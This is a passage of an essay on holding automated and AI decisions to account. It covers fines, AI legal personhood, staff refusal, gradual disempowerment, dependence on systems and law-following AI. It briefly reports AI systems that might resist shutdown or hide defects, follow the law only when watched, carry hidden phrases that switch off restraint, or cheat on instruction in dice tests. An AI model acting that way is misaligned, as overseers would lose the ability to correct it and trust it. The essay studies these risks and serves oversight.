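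Raising the chance of being caught has an advantage over raising the fine, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A start-up with €3 million in the bank faces the same maximum loss from a fine of €10 million as from one of €1 billion. The chance of being caught tends to fall as automation spreads. If a regulator can investigate 50 companies a year, it reaches 5 percent of 1,000 deployers but 0.5 percent of 10,000. The fine needed to deter the insurer then rises from €400 million to €4 billion. To test for this problem, the Stanford essay suggests imagining that use of a system grew a hundredfold and working out which means of explaining, stopping and correcting it would grow as well.

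Every weakness in the earlier checks lowers p. Few people complain about software they don't know about, and New York City's staff missed most of the possible hiring-law violations that state auditors found.

The formula also assumes that somebody does the calculation. Nobody gained from Australia's unlawful payment cancellations, and the department had apparently not noticed them. A penalty can prevent such failures only if fear of it makes managers look for faults they don't yet know about. Reducing fines for companies that find and report their own errors would give them a reason to look.

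Liability barely deters public bodies, because they pay with public money. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over its handling of childcare benefit data, the money moved from one part of the state to another. Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, by SBS News's count. That is nearly A$90 for every resident, including the people the scheme wrongly accused. Compensation is still worth paying because it reaches the victims, but it is funded by taxpayers who had no say, while the officials who met the savings target keep their salaries.

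Officials can make the same calculation for themselves, with F as a lost job, a reduced pension or a damaged reputation. Australia could raise F by letting its public service commission penalise people after they leave. But investigators might find it easier to identify the junior employee who operated the system than the department head who ignored legal advice, which would create another moral crumple zone. To avoid this, penalties would have to fall on the people who had the power to change the system, which would require records of who approved it and who received each warning.

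### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Some lawyers have proposed holding the AI system itself legally liable. A company is already a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission did not take up the idea.

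Supporters of giving AI agents their own assets or insurance point to cases where nobody seems to be at fault. An agent may take thousands of steps that neither its vendor nor its deployer could have foreseen, and a court that looks for negligence may find none. A victim could then collect from the agent's assets or insurance without proving which human made a mistake. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein add that advanced AI systems with rights to hold property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people.

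Opponents reply that legal personhood would mostly help humans escape liability. In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that people would use artificial persons as liability shields. Suppose a lender transfers its loan decisions to an AI "person" that owns €1 million. If the system wrongly refuses borrowers and causes €50 million in losses, the victims recover two cents per euro lost, and the lender keeps its profits.

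Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. When Moffatt took the case to a Canadian small-claims tribunal, the airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

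Suing a system would not deter it either, since software has no job or freedom to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, adds that engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but that this repairs a product without punishing anyone. He accepts that future systems might care about their own survival, but thinks giving them that motive could make things worse, since they might resist shutdown or hide their defects. This directly challenges Salib and Goldstein, though the strength of his argument depends on how reliably people could detect a system that was hiding something. For today's systems, DeBardeleben would leave liability with organisations but require them to turn it into limits and records before the system acts, because otherwise it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact".

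The compensation argument for personhood is weaker than it first appears, because compulsory insurance can give victims the same fund. Drivers must carry insurance, and a victim can collect from it even though the car is not a legal person. A legislature could likewise require deployers to insure their systems and to pay for wrongful decisions even when no one was negligent. The deployer's premiums would then rise with its errors.

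The American states of Idaho (in 2022) and Utah (in 2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws ensure that the defendant will be a human or an organisation, but a court still has to choose between the vendor and the deployer.

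## Control by staff, legislatures and the public

Courts and regulators mostly act after a decision has harmed somebody. Employees can sometimes prevent the harm by refusing to take part. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of several hundred people who supported Nixon's election opponent, and asked the agency to investigate them. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee's staff the following year.

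If software had chosen whose taxes to investigate, Dean would have needed only someone willing to change its settings. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that AI agents at the tax agency could single out political opponents without leaving any record of a conscious decision to do so.

### Employees who refuse, leak or resign

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) regard a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Officials who break the law for a superior also risk prosecution or a lawsuit, which an AI agent has no reason to fear.

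In one example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Even if the state is immune from lawsuits, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the note, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the relevant law covers only a "person" and the medical staff acted on a note they believed was real.

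Staff can restrain companies too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. But in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that company law has no equivalent of a parliament's loyal opposition, and that companies generally expect employees who disagree with management to resign.

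Managers can also ignore a warning. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 about errors she was seeing, but the scheme ran for more than two years after that. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside, and it became public only in 2020. Neither warning stopped the harm, but both later helped investigators establish who had known about it.

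### What changes as the staff leave

Suppose a benefits office with 400 caseworkers introduces software that drafts decisions, then stops replacing people who leave until only 40 reviewers remain. Eventually the software decides every claim and four employees maintain it.

A minister now orders the office to refuse claims from a district that voted for the opposition. If each employee who knows about the order has an independent 2 percent chance of openly refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that at least one of n employees does so is

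1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 400 employees this is almost certain. With 40 the chance is 55 percent, and with four it is 8 percent. The estimate for 400 employees is too optimistic, because colleagues share a boss and a fear of dismissal, so they don't decide independently. Replacing the caseworkers with 400 copies of one AI model wouldn't restore the original odds either, since the copies would mostly respond alike.

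| What employees can do | 400 caseworkers | 40 reviewers | Four maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an order | The minister needs many people to cooperate | Reviewers can reject drafts, if their quota leaves time | The minister needs one person to change a setting |
| Leak it | Many people see the order and its effects | Reviewers see the drafts, but perhaps not the rule behind them | Few people know, so managers can easily identify the source |
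| Notice odd cases | Caseworkers talk to claimants | Reviewers see mainly what the software shows them | Nobody looks at a case unless someone complains |
| Strike | Payments stop | Payments slow down | Payments continue |

Companies also depend on their customers, but this protects only some of the people they make decisions about. A borrower can move to another bank, whereas a job applicant rejected by hiring software is not a customer of the employer or the vendor.

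### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Whole countries depend on people in similar ways. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is a large part of why governments and markets serve people at all. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't run without them, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The paper argues that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

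A government needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues link public schooling and wider voting rights to the demand for skilled workers and motivated armies. By contrast, "rentier states" live off income such as oil revenue. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Companies need workers too, and households with wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output goes to labour.

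The argument then has five steps:

1. AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people, and companies and governments that keep people in those jobs fall behind their rivals.
2. Wages become a smaller share of income. Companies gain less by serving ordinary households, and governments collect more of their tax from AI businesses.
3. Governments lose less by ignoring their citizens. If they automate the police and the army, they also no longer depend on officers who might refuse an order.
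4. Companies that profit from AI use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the first three steps.
5. People end up unable to influence the institutions around them, and perhaps unable to obtain basic necessities.

People could lose control of governments and firms without any AI system rebelling, because each company and government only has to follow its own incentives. A government could tax AI businesses and share out the money, but people would then depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that keep their limits may fall behind those that don't.

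The paper's argument is based on incentives and history, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much automation would be too much. The evidence from oil states is also mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily.

### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, who studies AI's effects on power at the nonprofit Forethought, thinks the gradual disempowerment argument mistakes a loss of power by ordinary people for a loss by everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose labour they didn't need. But some people would still own companies or hold office, and AI systems that did what their owners wanted would keep those people in charge. Davidson guesses that a world where AI obeys people and everyone still loses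 power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't obey.

This objection is persuasive about executives and presidents, but it gives little reassurance to a benefit claimant, who would have no influence in either case. Owners also have only as much control as the law lets them use. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (Gramitto Ricci and Sautter, 2026) notes that in 2025 Texas adopted a million-dollar ownership threshold for putting proposals to a company's other shareholders. Smaller investors kept their shares but lost some of their influence, and AI was not the cause.

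A formal office can lose its power in the same way. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it. The monarchy shows that formal authority can remain after real authority is gone, but it is a poor example of an office losing power unnoticed, because British kings lost theirs through a civil war and a revolution.

In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. A lone individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite in this way. Cowen expects checks and balances to last because AI systems in, for example, China and America are unlikely to conspire with one another. But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues relies on competition and doesn't require a conspiracy. *Reframing AI Loss of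 Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. By that definition, people have always had some control and could lose some of it.

The sociological objection is that people resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, in a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people form movements and countries adopt technology at different speeds. Nevada's tool, for instance, was delayed because its accuracy was disappointing. Davidson likewise thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond as it appears. Slow adoption helps if people can still respond when they notice the problem.

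Institutions also treated people terribly when they were fully staffed by humans. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and mention genocide, but reply that even the worst states needed people and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. That is a very low minimum, and a better test is how governments treat people they already need less. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well, probably in part because they vote in large numbers. This suggests elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs, although today's workers also have a reason to support pensioners because they expect to become pensioners themselves. Unemployed people are a smaller and less popular group, and Robodebt and the cancelled payments show how weakly the same institutions protected them.

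### Why withdrawing a system gets harder

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, describes how an institution can lose the means to respond. Each task that software does well removes a chance for employees to practise explaining, questioning or correcting such work. The loss is hard to see at first because letters look better and decisions come faster. It appears later, when someone has to explain or refuse a decision. Yao calls this "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from individual loss of skill, since it can happen even if a few specialists can still do the work and a formal appeal exists. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the loss in any agency.

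An office that cuts its staff after automating decisions can become dependent on the software. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month and each caseworker can decide 25 a month by hand. The original 400 caseworkers could handle all of them, but the 40 remaining reviewers can handle only 1,000. If the office switches the software off, 9,000 more claims go unanswered every month. If hiring and training enough people takes six months, 54,000 claimants will be waiting by then. A manager who knows that the software gets 5 percent of claims wrong, or 500 a month, could reasonably decide that switching it off would be worse.

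Dependence on the vendor adds to the problem. The vendor may hold the only working description of the rules, store old claims in a format that other programs can't read, and employ the only people who can repair the system. The office could move to another vendor but would have to keep paying the first until the new system worked.

In 2018, Oregon's child welfare agency began using an algorithm, inspired by Allegheny County's, to help hotline staff decide which families to investigate. The agency announced in 2022 that it would stop using the algorithm, a few weeks after news coverage of possible racial bias in the Allegheny tool, and it switched to a structured set of questions that other states already used. It could withdraw the algorithm without interrupting the work because hotline staff had answered the calls and made the decisions all along.

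The Post Office could not do the same with Horizon. Every branch used the system for its sales and accounts, and would have had to close or keep books by hand without it. An attempt to replace Horizon with an IBM system failed before the Post Office lost in the High Court in 2019. In 2021 the Post Office announced a replacement of its own, due by 2025, but the project ran late and its estimated cost rose steeply. In 2025 the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon.

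### How people in Britain reacted

Whether citizens would resist such dependence is partly an empirical question. For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, registering their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The analysed sample of 1,198 people came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation.

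Each person read three descriptions of public services, covering tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each service, they saw one of five versions, chosen at random. In the first, human officials did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In the second, AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other three kept this AI but each added a problem: the government could no longer manage without it, citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them. After each description, people rated their trust in government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions.

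| Version | Trust in government, from 1 to 7 | Sense of lost control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| Efficient AI | 3.71 | About 4.5 |
| Efficient AI that the government depends on | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| Efficient AI that is hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| Efficient AI that is hard to understand | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading about efficient AI raised trust by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.62 points). It also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, or 0.25 standard deviations (interval 0.24 to 0.48 points). Wuttke and colleagues had predicted the rise in trust but made no prediction about control for this version. Reading about one of the three problems raised the sense of lost control much more, by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations. The share of people above the middle of the scale rose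 from 45.4 percent with human officials to 81.6 percent when the government depended on AI. About two-thirds of people who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI.

These results partly support both sides. Efficient services made people more trusting, which could help a government automate without much opposition, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But people reacted strongly once they learned about dependence, as Jedlička would expect. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success".

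The experiment can't show how strongly people would react to a real system, because the scenarios were hypothetical and the panel was not a random sample of the population. The tax description of dependence included systematic AI errors that nobody left in the office could trace, so some readers may have objected to the errors more than to the dependence. The study also measured whether people felt in control, which may differ from whether they were in control.

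### What legislatures can decide beforehand

A legislature can require agencies to get its approval before they automate a decision. The Knight Institute essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason for doing so, arguing that an AI system puts a policy into effect by changing how a society distributes resources and respect, so a democracy should examine it as it would any other policy.

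Germany has had a rule of this kind since 2017. Its general law on administrative procedure lets an authority fully automate a formal decision only if legislation permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. Under such a rule, the Australian employment department would have lost its permission to automate cancellations when parliament changed "must" to "may". Australian social security law also authorises decisions by computer, but in such general terms that parliament never had to consider that particular program. The German rule does not cover tax and benefit decisions, which fall under separate provisions, and an agency can avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. Good evidence of the rule's effect on decisions is hard to find.

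A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 2023 France allowed software to watch camera footage at large public events, including the 2024 Olympics, and alert staff to eight kinds of incident, such as a fire or an abandoned bag. The permission ran until March 2025, and the law required an independent evaluation. The evaluators found the software worked well for some incidents and badly for others. On the railways, only 21 of its 270 alerts about abandoned objects were useful. The government still tried to extend the trial. France's Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it didn't belong in the bill that contained it, and the government then put the extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The deadline led to good evidence and a new debate, but it did not make the government give up the software.

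Legislators can also reserve a task for people. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, so a health insurer can't leave that decision to software alone. The law makes a person responsible, but the reports about Cigna's doctors suggest that this person may not read the file.

Contracts can make it easier to stop using a system. Amsterdam wrote standard terms that require vendors of algorithmic systems to provide the information needed to explain and audit them. These terms became the basis for voluntary EU model clauses for public bodies. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to seek contract terms that let them move their data and acquire the vendor's knowledge. There is little evidence yet on whether such terms work. A public body could find out by testing its exit plan,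 for example by running one district without the system for a week.

### What staff and the public can do

German works councils, which employees elect, have one of the strongest workplace powers over software. An employer generally can't introduce a system capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance unless the council agrees or an arbitration board decides the dispute. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a company where employees used their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The councils' power is meant to protect employees, not the people they make decisions about, but a council in a benefits office might use it to bargain for more time per case, which would also help claimants.

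Amsterdam has tried consulting the people affected. From 2022 the city asked its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, about Smart Check, a program meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The council opposed it, but the city went ahead with a trial in 2023. The trial found new patterns of bias and no clear improvement over the caseworkers, and these results, rather than the council's objections, led the city to drop the program later that year. The council had been right to object, but a panel with the power to delay a system until such a test was complete would have had more influence.

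Whistleblower laws protect employees who report wrongdoing, but sometimes don't cover how they gather evidence of it. Richard Boyle, a debt collector at the Australian Taxation Office, complained internally and then told journalists in 2018 that the office was too aggressive in taking money from taxpayers' bank accounts. Prosecutors charged him over how he had gathered evidence, and the courts held that the law protected his complaint but not the photographs and recordings he had made to support it. He pleaded guilty to four charges in 2025, and the judge recorded no conviction. An employee who photographed a screen to show that a program was refusing valid claims could also be prosecuted.

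### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If employees who might refuse orders are going to leave, institutions could try to build refusal into the software. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in powerful government roles be "law-following". Such an agent would serve its superiors loyally but refuse to break important laws, including the constitution and the criminal law. It would have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer this approach to a complete ban on government AI agents, partly because officials may need AI to supervise other AI systems. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress refuse to fund a government AI agent until the agency has shown, by a specified test, that the agent follows the law.

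The funding condition is only a proposal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describe law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" form of technology. Companies have begun to do something similar voluntarily. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to train into its models. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* highlights a passage that tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters.

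Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* itself and can change it. An essay in Lawfare, an online legal publication, objects that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. The document also covers only models for general access. It says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so a government that bought a specialised model would need to find out what that model would refuse to do.

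Training may also fail to produce lasting obedience to the law, the central criticism in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the difficulty. A model might follow the law only while people are watching, or a hidden phrase might switch off its restraint. In dice tests by Köbis and colleagues, the older models nearly always cheated when told to. An agency would have to run such tests on its own system without the system detecting them, and repeat them after every update.

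Even an agent that reliably followed the law could not fully replace staff with consciences. Dutch courts accepted the ruinous childcare repayments until 2019, so a law-following agent would probably have demanded them too, while a caseworker who met the parents might have hesitated. An agent that relied on the assurance to cabinet that Robodebt needed no change in the law would also have gone ahead. Refusing an order also does little if nobody else hears about it, because the official who gave it can try a different program. Walters kept Dean's list and gave it to Congress. A law-following agent would need a way to report an unlawful order to someone outside the agency, and a rule about when to do so.
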